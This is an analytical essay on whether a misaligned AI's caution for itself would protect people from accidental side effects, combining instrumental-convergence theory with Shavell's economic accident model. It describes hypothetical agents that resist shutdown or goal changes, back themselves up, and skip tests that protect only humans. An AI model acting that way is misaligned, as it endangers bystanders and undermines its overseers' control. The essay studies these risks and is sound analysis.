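# Whether a misaligned AI's caution for itself would protect people from its side effects

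## What does the argument claim, and what does it assume?

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers did not intend. Most writing on misaligned systems concerns harm they might do to people deliberately or knowingly, but they might also harm people by accident. A capable system has reason to avoid accidents that would destroy it or wreck its plans. The argument claims that this caution would not protect people from accidents that would harm them but not the system or its plans.

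Suppose an AI agent runs a chemical plant and is about to try a new process without knowing everything the process gives off. The process might release a vapour that would corrode the agent's own processors, which are in a building on the site, or a solvent that would seep into the groundwater and poison a nearby town's water supply. The agent's goal is to make as much of the chemical as it can over the coming years, and the town plays no part in that goal. The agent spends a week testing for corrosive vapour because the test could save it from destruction. It skips the groundwater test, which would also take a week but could not save it from any loss. It then starts the process and poisons the town, without intending to hurt anyone or knowing that it would.

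A car maker in Flint, Michigan, was once in a position somewhat like the agent's. In April 2014 the city began to draw its tap water from the Flint River to save money, and residents complained at once about the colour and the smell. According to Michigan Radio's *How people in Flint were stripped of a basic human need* (2015), workers at a General Motors engine plant then noticed rust on the parts. The company tried treating the water, had little success, and brought in clean water by truck. Eight months after the switch, it connected the plant to a neighbouring township's supply. *Vicarious structural racism and infant health disparities in Michigan* dates the company's complaints to October 2014 and the first action by city leaders to September 2015. General Motors did not cause the problem, and its managers need not have been indifferent to the town. But the plant's new supply did nothing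 for residents, who went on drinking river water that was leaching lead out of the city's pipes.

### Why almost any goal gives an agent reason to look after itself

The half of the argument about the processors relies on reasoning from the 2000s. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes an artificial agent, very roughly, as an AI system that has goals in the outside world and beliefs about it, and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. A final goal is something the agent values for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else, as money is for most people.

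Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that some instrumental goals would appear in sufficiently advanced systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off or destroyed, so by its own standard being off is about as bad as an outcome can be, and it will act to prevent that even without a fear of death or a survival instinct. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro extended this reasoning to damage in general. Such a system would have reason to harden itself physically, store its data redundantly, and keep the copies in several places, because damage is usually local.

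The same reasoning applies to the robot's goal. If someone rewrites the chess robot to play checkers too, it will play less chess, so it has reason to resist the change. It even has reason to be wary of improving itself. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to deliberate carefully before altering their code, because a mistake that subtly changed their goal would spoil everything they did afterwards, as judged by their current goal. This is an example of self-regarding caution, the care an agent takes because an accident would damage it or its goals.

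Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual form, with conditions. Some means are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Staying in existence is one such means, if the final goal extends some way into the future. Keeping the goal unchanged is another, and Bostrom thought it in a sense more fundamental. A software agent that can copy itself need not care much about any particular machine, because a copy with the same goal will carry on the work. In the chemical plant, the agent's interest in the vapour test therefore depends on whether it has a backup elsewhere. Bostrom also listed exceptions, such as an agent that might change its goals to win the trust of others, or because storing part of a goal takes more resources than that part's likely effect would justify.

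*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) still uses this reasoning to explain why a general agent may come to protect itself, and adds that people may also build in self-preservation as a goal directly. Some would do so because they would be happy to see AI replace humanity, others because they want to interact with something more like a person.

### The reassuring argument and the reply

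If capable agents look after themselves this well, accidents might seem to be a problem only for weak systems. The reassuring argument is roughly that an agent able to cause a catastrophe must be very good at predicting the effects of its actions, and an agent that good at prediction would not cause a catastrophe by accident. Any catastrophe would then be one the agent intended or at least foresaw, so people need to worry about the agent's goals and not its clumsiness.

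*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's safety plan, contains something close to this. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) separate misalignment, where an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, from mistakes, where it causes harm without realising it. Their example of a mistake is an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line and causes an outage because it does not know the line needs maintenance. They judge severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, and leave it out of the paper's scope. The first remedy they list is to make the AI more capable. The others are to keep it out of situations with extreme stakes, to check the safety of its actions, and to deploy it in stages.

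Shah and colleagues' reason is that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well when there is no adversary, and has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. That seems right when a system's operators do the testing, or when the system itself tests for the outcomes they care about. It is much less clear for a misaligned agent that decides for itself what to test. Shah and colleagues say that their categories overlap, and the poisoned town falls in the overlap because the agent has goals its makers did not intend and also does not know about the harm.

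The reply to the reassuring argument has four premises. In this reply, "care" means the time or resources an agent uses to make an accident less likely, such as by testing, delaying or choosing a safer method.

1. An agent's competence serves the agent's goals.
2. Care costs something.
3. People's losses are not among the costs that the agent counts.
4. Some accidents hurt people and leave the agent's goals untouched.
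5. Therefore, however competent the agent is, it has no reason to spend anything on preventing those accidents.

The first premise applies what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent has to choose what to use that skill on. A very capable agent could find out almost anything about its new process, but it will not find out everything, and it has no reason to look for facts that could not change what it does.

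The conclusion follows even if taking care uses little time or resources. An agent that wants to make a chemical loses something by waiting a week for a test, and if it gives the town's water no weight, it gains nothing in return. If the test took no time or resources, the agent would have no reason to run it or to avoid it, and the premises would not determine what it did. They also don't determine how much care an agent takes when it would bear part of the loss itself.

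*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) showed how ordinary engineering could produce an AI that gives no weight to people's losses. Suppose a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also short out sockets or damage walls, and nobody can list everything. Amodei and colleagues wrote that an objective covering one aspect of the environment "may implicitly express indifference" over the other aspects, so an agent pursuing it might cause major disruption for a tiny advantage at its task. Although such an agent gives side effects no weight for or against, Amodei and colleagues expected them to be bad for people on average, because the present state of the world may already reflect what people prefer, and a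 disturbance tends to move away from it.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts safety problems by where the design went wrong. Some come from poor training data or from a model too weak to represent its surroundings, and more competence would help with those. Side effects come from a wrong objective, which leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". This matters for the argument that an AI's caution for itself would protect people, because an agent that never makes an error by its own standard can still knock over a vase.

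### Harm that an agent intends, accepts or does not foresee

Amodei and colleagues use the word "accident" from the designer's point of view, for cases where the designer had one thing in mind and the system did something harmful and unexpected. In that sense, a robot that saw the vase, predicted the crash and drove on has still had an accident. The agent's point of view is more useful for the present question because it lets us distinguish three cases.

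The agent might *intend* the harm. For example, it might poison townspeople to stop them from closing the plant. Omohundro's chess robot does something similar when it kills the engineer who keeps trying to unplug it, since nothing in its goal of playing chess counts against murder.

The agent might *foresee and accept* the harm. It calculates that solvent will reach the groundwater, and goes ahead because the new process yields more. Omohundro was describing this kind of harm when he said that systems gathering resources would not particularly care whom they hurt on the way.

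Or the agent might *not foresee* the harm, either because it never looked or because it judged the harm unlikely. From here on, "accident" means a harmful side effect that the agent did not foresee or thought improbable. A side effect is any consequence that is not part of the agent's goal.

Arguments about dangerous AI mostly concern harm that an agent intends or accepts, but the reassuring argument and the reply to it concern harm that the agent does not foresee. If an agent gives no weight to people's losses, foresight makes no difference to what happens to the town. If the agent had tested the groundwater and found poison, it would have started the process anyway, and its greater competence would only have turned an accident into harm it knowingly accepted. Foresight does matter for accidents that would also damage the agent, because the agent will act on what it learns about them. It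 may also matter to people outside, because somebody else might find the result of the agent's groundwater test.

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar draw a similar distinction for much simpler machines in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2021). They classify side effects by seven properties, including severity, reversibility and whether the agent can observe them. Another property, exclusivity, is whether a side effect stops the agent from completing its task. Self-driving cars in Boston, programmed not to run into obstacles, stopped for seagulls that would not move. This blocked the task, and developers later programmed the cars to edge forward and startle the birds. A car that soaks pedestrians by driving fast through puddles can still complete its task, and it arrives sooner. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that side effects that block the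 task are relatively easy to identify, while those that don't are typically hard to spot at design time.

The distinction was originally about what designers can notice, but it also applies to a misaligned agent. The agent has reason to search in advance for accidents that would stop its work, but nothing it tracks would reveal an accident that soaks or poisons bystanders.

The taxonomy also distinguishes observing an effect from knowing that it is unwanted. A robot may observe the scratch it has made on a wall and not know that anyone minds. In the systems that Saisubramanian and colleagues survey, a common remedy is to turn user feedback into a penalty, so that the machine learns the scratch is unwanted and is also penalized for it. A misaligned agent can have the knowledge without the penalty. An agent intelligent enough to be dangerous could probably predict accurately that people want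 clean water, but that would give it no reason to keep the water clean unless its goals already included what people want.

### Where the argument can fail

Strict indifference is the assumption most open to challenge. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that misalignment comes in degrees, so even a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned. Showing that an AI would give human beings almost no weight takes further argument, which Thorstad does not find in the standard examples. One example is a simple agent that was trained to open chests with keys and ended up collecting keys for their own sake. Language models, by contrast, have learned from a large part of what people have written, including writing about morality. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer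 whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

That exchange is weak evidence here because the model gives up nothing by refusing in conversation, while what happens to the town depends on whether an agent will give up a week of production. The general point, that agents can have several goals at once, is stronger. An agent that counts people's losses even slightly has *some* reason to test the groundwater, so the conclusion no longer follows as stated.

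The argument also assumes that harms to people alone can be separated from harms that damage the agent's goals too. In the plant example, this division is clean by stipulation. It was less clean in Flint, where rust on engine parts was also a sign of what the water might be doing to pipes. An agent that relies on the town's technicians and power lines would lose something if the town fell ill. And before the agent knows what a danger is, it may not be able to tell whom the danger would harm, so a search on its own behalf could turn up threats to other people.

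Lastly, the agent has to plan for its own future, since otherwise it would have no caution for itself. Several philosophers question how much instrumental reasoning can predict about what an agent will do. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes this reasoning as a single step, from "self-preservation would help agents with a wide range of goals" to "such agents are likely to pursue self-preservation", and finds that concluding from there that AI will be catastrophically hard to shut down requires substantial further assumptions. Thorstad questions the same step by pointing out that money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank. Tarsney is more sympathetic and, for agents that maximise expected utility, finds at least an element of truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But Tarsney also proves that such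 general tendencies often cannot be used to rank an agent's options without some knowledge of its final goals.

These objections target predictions that AI systems will seize power or fight their operators. Predicting that an AI will keep corrosive vapour off its own processors is far more modest, and few long-term goals would benefit from a ruined computer. This part of the argument therefore probably withstands most of the criticism, though not for every kind of agent. An agent whose goal is complete when tonight's batch is complete has no reason to test for corrosion that would show next month. Goal preservation also depends on design. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalised Omohundro's argument mathematically and looked for cases where it fails. They concluded that the ability to modify itself is harmless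 to an agent only if the agent anticipates the effects of the modification and judges them by its current goals. An agent built differently may change its own goals without treating that as a loss.

Some evidence suggests that real systems may be worse planners than the argument assumes. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides AI models' errors into a consistent part, where a model goes wrong in the same direction each time, and a part that varies between runs of the same task. In several settings, the varying part made up a larger share of the errors in bigger, more capable models, though the pattern differed between experiments. Hägele and colleagues think this suggests that future AIs will sometimes cause industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Such an agent might skip both the groundwater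 test and the vapour test. The town would be safer than the argument implies if the agent gave some weight to people's losses, or if the harms also affected the agent. Poor planning would make the town less safe, because it would lose even the protection it gets from an agent that looks after itself.

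## How much care does an agent take when part of the loss falls on others?

An agent that would lose nothing in an accident has no reason to prevent it. But in many accidents the agent would lose something and people would lose far more, and it is less obvious how careful the agent would be to avoid those. Economists developed a model of such cases to work out how courts should treat drivers, factory owners and others who hurt strangers by accident. The model needs only a small change to fit an AI agent.

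### The accident model

Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) sets out the standard version. An "injurer", someone who might cause an accident, chooses an amount x to spend on care. The probability of an accident is then p(x), and an accident would do harm h. More care makes an accident less likely, but with diminishing returns, so the first day of checks does more good than the tenth. The total expected cost is the cost of care plus the probability of an accident times the harm, or x + p(x)h. Shavell treats the best level of care as the one that minimizes this total.

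In this version, the whole harm falls on a stranger, so a purely self-interested injurer would take no care unless a court might make it pay. If the court always charges the injurer for the full harm, a rule called strict liability, then the injurer's own expected cost is x + p(x)h, and self-interest leads it to the best level of care.

A misaligned AI agent may have no court to worry about, but an accident can still damage its goals directly. So the harm has to be split in two. Let L_A be the agent's own stake, meaning what the agent itself would lose in the accident, and let L_H be the human loss, meaning what people would lose in the same accident. An agent that is indifferent to people chooses x to minimise

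x + p(x)L_A

while a chooser who counted everyone would minimise

x + p(x)(L_A + L_H).

The agent considered here gives the human loss, L_H, a weight w of 0, so it counts only its own loss, L_A. An agent with a weight between 0 and 1 would count L_A + wL_H, and its level of care would fall somewhere between that of an agent that counts only its own loss and that of one that counts both losses in full.

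Both choosers add care until one more unit would reduce the expected loss they count by exactly one unit. The agent counts only its own loss, so it stops where −p′(x)L_A = 1, with −p′(x) standing for how much one more unit of care lowers the probability. The chooser who counts everyone stops where −p′(x)(L_A + L_H) = 1. This chooser takes more care because each reduction in probability avoids a larger loss. Neither aims for zero risk, because at some point the burden of another day of checks exceeds the harm it could prevent.

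### The chemical plant in numbers

Take the chemical plant again and measure everything in days of production, so that a day spent testing costs one. Suppose that this time a single accident would do both kinds of damage, with a vapour that ruins the agent's processors and also poisons the town. The chance of this is 0.1 if the agent does no testing, and each day of testing divides the remaining chance by about 2.7. As a formula,

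p(x) = p0·e^(−kx),

where p0 is the probability with no care (0.1) and k is the effectiveness of a unit of care (1). The accident would cost the agent 1,000 days of production. Put the town's loss at 999,000 in the same units, so that the two add up to a million. These numbers are purely illustrative. Nobody has measured them for a real system, and there is no agreed rate for converting lives into days of chemical output.

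With this formula, one more unit of care reduces the expected loss by k·p(x)·L, where L is whatever loss the chooser counts. The chooser adds care until that reduction falls to 1, the cost of the unit. By then the probability p(x) is 1/(kL), and the chooser has taken ln(k·p0·L)/k units of care. If k·p0·L is 1 or less, even the first bit of care saves no more than it costs, so the chooser takes none.

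The self-interested agent counts only its own loss of 1,000. It tests for about 4.6 days, which lowers the probability from 0.1 to 0.001 and leaves an expected human loss of 999. Someone who counted the full million would test for about 11.5 days, lowering the probability to 0.000001 and the expected human loss to about 1. The agent skips the extra seven days of testing because they would reduce its own expected loss by less than 1, even though they would reduce people's by almost 1,000.

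The table repeats the calculation for other amounts, keeping the human loss at 999,000.

| Loss the chooser counts | Days of testing | Probability of the accident | Expected human loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 11.5 | 0.000001 | about 1 |
| 10,000 | 6.9 | 0.0001 | about 100 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 0.001 | 999 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 0.01 | 9,990 |
| 10 or less | 0 | 0.1 | 99,900 |

The agent's caution protects the town considerably, even though the agent only wants to save its processors. With no testing, the expected human loss would be 99,900, and the agent's testing removes 99 percent of it. This is a shared harm, one that damages both the agent's goals and people. The remaining loss is still about a thousand times what a chooser who counted everyone would leave.

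The solvent in the groundwater is a human-only harm, which does not affect the agent's goals. L_A is therefore 0, and the agent does no testing, whatever the values of p0 and k. Shavell notes that the model's results still hold when care has several components. An agent facing both dangers would decide on each test separately, with 4.6 days for the vapour and none for the groundwater.

The agent also leaves the human loss out of its calculation. If the town were ten times as large, a chooser who counted everyone's losses would test for another 2.3 days. The agent would still test for 4.6 days, because it would have no more to lose itself, and the expected human loss would rise from 999 to 9,990.

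The reassuring argument was about competence, which enters the model mainly through k. An agent a thousand times better at testing could reduce the probability of the shared accident to one in a million in about a quarter of an hour, lowering the expected human loss to about 1. So the argument has merit for shared harms, as long as a more competent agent doesn't also take on more dangerous projects. It doesn't apply to human-only harms, because L_A is 0 however large k is.

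In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) trained an agent by trial and error in a simulated grid world, where it had to collect wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory, make a box and leave. A second agent needed the same key. When the first agent's reward gave no weight to the second agent, it learned to leave with the key. The first agent would have lost 1 point by returning the key, and the second agent lost 90 points without it. This small experiment shows that an agent that gives others zero weight can learn to do a lot of damage for a tiny gain, as the model implies. It isn't evidence about how much weight a real AI system would give to people, because the researchers set the weight to zero themselves.

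The agent also chooses how often to do the risky thing, which Shavell calls the level of activity and separates from the level of care. A driver, for example, can drive less as well as more carefully. At the plant, the agent expects to lose about 5.6 days by running the new process, 4.6 to testing and 1 to the remaining risk to itself. With that much testing, the expected loss to everyone together is about 1,005 days. A process that adds between 5.6 and 1,005 days of production therefore looks worthwhile to the agent but leaves everyone together worse off. Some of these processes would be worthwhile with more testing, since the best level of care reduces the total expected loss to about 12.5 days. Others, such as one that adds 8 days, should not go ahead at all.

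### Actors that can lose only what they own

Many people and companies could cause more harm than they could pay for. Lawyers call them "judgment proof", because a court's judgment against them cannot recover the full amount. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone who owns $30,000 and might cause $100,000 of harm treats the accident like one that would cause $30,000 of harm, since either would take everything they own. Shavell's larger example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear power plant, where an accident could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build a plant that it shouldn't, and then spend too little on making it safe.

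An injurer whose assets y are less than the harm minimises x + p(x)y, which is the AI agent's problem with y in place of L_A. Shavell proved that under strict liability an injurer with assets below some threshold takes no care, and that above this threshold care increases with assets.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports strong evidence, from studies of environmental damage, that companies take less care when part of the loss falls on others. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, adds that even large firms can be judgment proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages, when the possible accident is a catastrophe.

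An AI agent's "assets" are everything it could lose that matters to its goals. For many agents, these would be little more than their continued existence and the work it lets them do, so being destroyed is the worst thing that can happen to them. Suppose one process has a one in a thousand chance of an explosion that would destroy the plant, and the agent with it, and kill ten workers. A second process has the same chance of an explosion that would destroy both and kill everyone in the town. If the second process is a day quicker, such an agent will choose it. Once an accident is bad enough to destroy the agent, further harm to people doesn't add to the agent's loss.

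Making AI systems legally responsible for the harm they do would not fix this. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that injured people could end up "pursuing empty remedies against assetless AI defendants" while the companies that profit from those systems escape liability.

Shavell discusses several remedies for human injurers, including compulsory insurance and making a richer second party, such as an employer, liable. Both bring in somebody who has more to lose and some influence over the injurer. Insurers can charge careless injurers more if they can see how careful each one is. Otherwise compulsory insurance can backfire, because a fully insured injurer bears none of the loss and so takes no care. With an AI agent, these remedies would have to work through its developers or operators, so they depend on those people still being able to control it.

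### What gives an agent more or less to lose

The example assumed a stake of 1,000. A real agent's stake could be much higher or lower, because it depends on how much the accident would set back the agent's goals.

Suppose the agent keeps a copy of itself in another city that could be running on new processors within ten days of an accident. The agent's own loss from an accident then falls from 1,000 to 10. With k = 1 and p0 = 0.1, k·p0·L_A is exactly 1, so the agent stops testing altogether. The probability of an accident goes back up to 0.1, and the expected human loss rises from 999 to 99,900. The agent's own expected cost falls from 5.6 to 1, so it would give up as much as 4.6 days of production to have the backup. This is a case of shielding, where an agent protects itself from an accident instead of making the accident less likely, and it puts the agent in much the same position as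 Shavell's fully insured injurer.

An AI agent has less reason to be careful if it expects its developer to restore it from a saved version after any accident, even if it never made a copy of itself. Companies can be in a similar position. Governments often cannot credibly promise to let an important industry fail, and Trout notes that companies that expect a rescue have less reason to be careful.

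The agent's planning horizon also matters. An agent whose goal covers only the next ten days of production can lose only those ten days, so it again takes no care. An agent with a longer horizon may still discount the future. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe the usual method, a "discount factor" that makes a reward count for less the longer the agent must wait for it. If the plant would run forever and the agent multiplies each day's production by 0.999 for every day of waiting, its future production is worth 1,000 today, which is the stake in the example. With a factor of 0.99 it is worth 100, and with a factor of 0.9 only 10. So a moderately impatient agent might do no testing, even when an accident would end it permanently.

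An agent that expects its operators to shut it down soon also has little to lose. If it is 99 percent sure that they will switch it off next week whatever it does, an accident takes away only a one percent chance of 1,000 days, or 10 days on average.

Companies near bankruptcy offer a partial comparison. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a firm that goes bankrupt loses its future profits as well as its present assets. This "survival motive" gives the firm more to lose than it has in Shavell's model. If an accident is the most likely cause of bankruptcy, the firm may take more care than is efficient. If poor profits are the more likely cause, it takes less care than its limited assets alone would suggest, because every dollar spent on safety brings bankruptcy closer.

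Trout also cites studies that found financially distressed firms had less safe products or more workplace injuries, though tight budgets could explain those findings without any survival motive. An AI agent could be in the same position if its operators will replace it when output falls. Spending a week on testing might protect it from the vapour but get it switched off for missing its target.

An easily satisfied goal can make an agent either less careful or more careful. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, suggested that if people can't make AI systems reliably safe, they could still reduce the danger by building systems whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy. Shulman was concerned with whether such systems would attack people or cooperate with them. For accidents, the suggestion has a drawback. An agent that wants 1,000 days' worth of the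 chemical and already has 990 can lose only the last ten, so it is no longer careful. But a limited goal can also give an agent more time to be careful. If it needs 100 days of production and has 300 days to get them, it can spend a week testing and still reach its goal, so it might as well look thoroughly for anything that threatens those 100 days.

So far the agent has been risk-neutral, meaning it considers a one in ten chance of losing 1,000 exactly as bad as a certain loss of 100. A risk-averse agent would consider the gamble worse and take more care. *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion* (Friehe, 2007) finds that some risk-averse injurers who cannot pay in full spend more on care than some who can. If an agent dreaded its own destruction so much that it acted as though its stake were 10,000, it would test for 6.9 days, and the expected human loss would fall to about 100.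 An agent that liked gambling would take less care than a risk-neutral one. Risk aversion would not make the agent more careful with the groundwater, because L_A is still 0 there.

The agents with the most to lose are patient and ambitious, have no backup, and expect to survive for a long time. If an accident would end an agent's plans, and those plans were worth a billion days of production, the agent would cut the probability of the accident to one in a billion. That is safer for the town than anything in the table. But an AI with enormous long-term plans and a strong interest in surviving is also the kind people have most reason to fear would harm them deliberately. Such a cautious agent could also well make a backup early on, which would leave it with less to lose in an accident.

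### A test case from banking

Before the financial crisis of 2008, Alan Greenspan relied on banks' self-interest to protect other people's money. Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, for more than eighteen years, had long argued that banks' concern for their own shareholders checked risk better than government regulation did. In October 2008, the month after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, he had to explain to a committee of Congress what had gone wrong. In his prepared statement, *Testimony of Dr. Alan Greenspan* (Greenspan, 2008), he wrote that people who had relied on lenders' self-interest, "myself especially", were "in a state of shocked disbelief". According to the U.S. Congress transcript of the hearing, he told the chairman, Henry Waxman, "I made a mistake in presuming" that self-interest made banks the best protectors of their own shareholders.

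Given the accident model, we would expect banks to neglect losses to homeowners and taxpayers. But Greenspan was shocked that the banks had failed to protect themselves. His statement contains two explanations, and the model accounts for one much better than the other.

The first is about who held the loans. Lenders were making "subprime" mortgages, which went to borrowers with poor credit, and firms called securitizers pooled these loans and sold them to investors. Greenspan said demand became so strong that too many lenders and securitizers thought they could sell the loans on before their shareholders' capital was at risk, so they had no incentive to check the loans' quality. In the model, this is the case where L_A is close to zero, or at least where the lenders believed it was. Greenspan's remedy also fits the model, since he wanted securitizers to have a stake by keeping a meaningful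 part of the securities they issued.

The second explanation is that banks misjudged the probabilities. Their risk models generally used data from only the previous two decades, which Greenspan called "a period of euphoria". He thought that data from periods of stress would have led to much higher capital requirements. The accident model excludes this mistake because it assumes that the agent knows p(x). Suppose instead that the agent at the plant believes the chance of an accident without testing is 0.001, when it is really 0.1. It calculates k·p0·L_A as 1, so it doesn't test. If it had known the real chance, it would have tested for 4.6 days. Without testing, its own expected loss is 100 and the town's is 99,900.

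In the U.S. Congress transcript, Greenspan says that bank loan officers knew far more about their borrowers and the risks involved than even the Federal Reserve's best regulators, so the banks apparently had the knowledge they needed. If that is right, the people with the relevant skill often had no reason to use it, or the firm relied on models fitted to the wrong years. This gives some support to the premise that an agent's competence serves its goals. It also suggests that self-interest can fail to make an agent careful even when the agent has a stake in the outcome.

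This is only one case, though, and Greenspan was not a neutral witness. Waxman accused the Federal Reserve of ignoring advice to use its power to stop irresponsible lending. John Snow, a former Treasury secretary, told the same hearing that the crisis had no single cause, and all three witnesses thought that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored mortgage companies, had played a significant part.

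A bank is also a group of people with different interests. An employee may earn a bonus from a deal that later ruins the shareholders, so a bank that seems to neglect its own interests may have employees who are pursuing their own. An AI agent with a single goal might not have this internal conflict. The case is therefore better evidence that a low stake produces carelessness than of how often an agent with a high stake would be careless.

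### Where the model is too simple

The most serious difficulty is probably that the agent doesn't know the probabilities. It can underestimate a danger or overestimate it. If it overestimates the danger, it would take more care than the model predicts, and people would benefit if the harm would fall on them too. The agent can also spend resources on learning more, by running small trials or reading about similar plants. But investigating a danger is itself a form of care, so the agent will do it only where the danger might affect its own interests.

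The model also has only one agent. Shavell considers accidents that several injurers cause together, such as an explosion at a refinery run by two firms. If the firms act independently and each pays only a share of the damage, both take too little care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own spending. The same thing could happen among AI agents. Suppose ten agents share the plant and each would lose 100 in the accident. Each would add testing only until the probability of an accident fell to 0.01, because it would lose more than it gained from another day. Together they would leave the town with ten times the risk that a single agent with 1,000 at stake would. A hundred agents with 10 at stake each would do no testing. Injurers who act together avoid this problem, so ten copies of one agent that all cared about the plant's total output would behave like the single agent.

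Victims can sometimes protect themselves, too. In Shavell's simplest model only the injurer can affect the risk, but he also covers accidents that victims can help prevent, as when a pedestrian looks before crossing. The townspeople could test their own water, and they have a strong incentive to do so because they would bear the loss. But they may not know that the plant has changed its process or what to test for.

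Finally, the model is limited to one hazard at a time and to agents that know whom the hazard would hurt. In the example, the agent can judge separately whether the vapour test and the groundwater test are worth doing only because it already knows what each poison does. An agent that didn't know this might have to look for both at once.

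## Which disasters would hurt both the agent and people?

The agent at the chemical plant knew what each poison did, so it could treat the corrosive vapour as a threat to itself and ignore the solvent. Larger disasters also differ in what they damage. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) loosely groups possible causes of extinction by origin, separating outside threats, such as an asteroid impact, from threats that people create, such as war or a catastrophic physics accident. For an agent deciding how careful to be, the origin matters less than what the disaster would damage. People could start a nuclear war or a pandemic by mistake, but only the war would destroy data centres.

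Suppose an agent runs on ordinary hardware in ordinary data centres and has a goal unrelated to living things. It needs electricity, spare parts and new chips. Losing its human workforce would hurt almost any present-day AI, but only indirectly, and it is easier to start with how each disaster affects the equipment.

### Disasters that break machines

The agent and people have most in common when a disaster destroys buildings, wiring or supply lines, because both rely on these.

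In a nuclear war, blast and fire would destroy power stations, chip factories and data centres along with the cities around them. The electromagnetic pulse from a warhead that explodes high in the atmosphere is a greater threat to the agent than to people, because it can damage electronics and power grids over a wide area without injuring anyone directly.

The later effects of a nuclear war would be harder on people than on the agent. Smoke from burning cities would ruin harvests by dimming the sun and cooling the ground. The smoke would also cut the output of solar panels, but servers run well in the cold. A radiation dose of 4 or 5 grays kills about half of the people who receive it and go untreated, while many ordinary chips survive ten times that dose. An underground data centre with its own power supply might keep running through a war that starved most of the people who survived the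 explosions.

If a power grid collapsed, computers would stop at once, and water pumps and hospitals soon afterwards. An agent that draws its electricity from the public grid therefore has a good reason not to cause a blackout. But it can shield itself fairly easily. Data centres already have backup generators, and an agent with its own power plant would lose little if the surrounding region lost power.

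An agent would find it harder to shield itself from a breakdown of world trade. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and most of those chips come from factories in Taiwan. No agent could quickly rebuild that industry by itself. But people could be hurt much sooner than the agent, because existing servers would go on working for years, while a country that imports most of its food could be hungry within months. A collapse of trade would badly set back an agent with plans for the next century but would barely affect one with a goal for the next six months.

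An accident in a high-energy physics experiment is the clearest case of a shared harm. Some people have worried that particle collisions might create a form of matter that converts whatever it touches, or make empty space collapse into a different state. Physicists consider such accidents extremely unlikely, partly because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years without causing one. Such an accident would kill everyone on Earth and destroy the agent's processors and backups. The agent would count only its own loss when deciding how much checking to do, but because it would lose everything, it would still have a strong reason to check.

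### Why biology is the clearest dividing line

A pandemic would hurt people without directly damaging the agent's servers, because a virus can reproduce only inside living cells. Most poisons also work by interfering with a chemical process that keeps a body alive. Lead damages a child's brain at concentrations that do not harm a steel pump. The General Motors engine plant in Flint switched water supplies because of corrosion, and would have had no reason to switch if lead had reached the water without it.

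People also depend on other organisms for food. Anything that kills crops, the insects that pollinate them, or the animals people eat will eventually kill people as well. None of this affects a processor, so an agent that caused a worldwide crop failure could carry on working.

Self-replicating organisms unlike existing life could harm both people and the agent. Biologists have discussed "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. Immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, and so might the predators and viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check. The bacteria could then spread through people, animals and plants. The worst direct harm to the agent might be bacterial growth in the pipes that cool its hardware.

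The closest equivalent to a biological virus for machines is malicious software, which copies itself from computer to computer but cannot infect a body. An agent would guard against it for its own sake. People would get some benefit, since hospitals and banks run on computers too, but those defences would not stop a biological virus.

Chemical pollution can hurt people with or without hurting the agent. Salt, acid and soot can corrode electrical contacts or clog fans, so the agent has reason to keep them out of the air around its machines. It has no such reason to keep out a solvent that causes cancer twenty years later. Even with corrosive pollution, the agent can protect itself by filtering the air that enters one building, without protecting people outside.

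The agent's goal also affects which disasters would hurt both it and people. An agent that wanted to grow as much wheat as possible would guard against wheat diseases as carefully as the chemical maker guards against corrosive vapour, which would make everyone who eats wheat safer. But it wouldn't guard against a disease that affected only people. Engineers would probably give most industrial AIs goals that involve living things in some way, if only through customers, but they can't count on a misaligned agent keeping that part of its goal.

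### How much heat and humidity can people and computers stand?

Researchers have measured tolerance for heat more thoroughly than tolerance for most other hazards. On paper, computers are the more delicate of the two.

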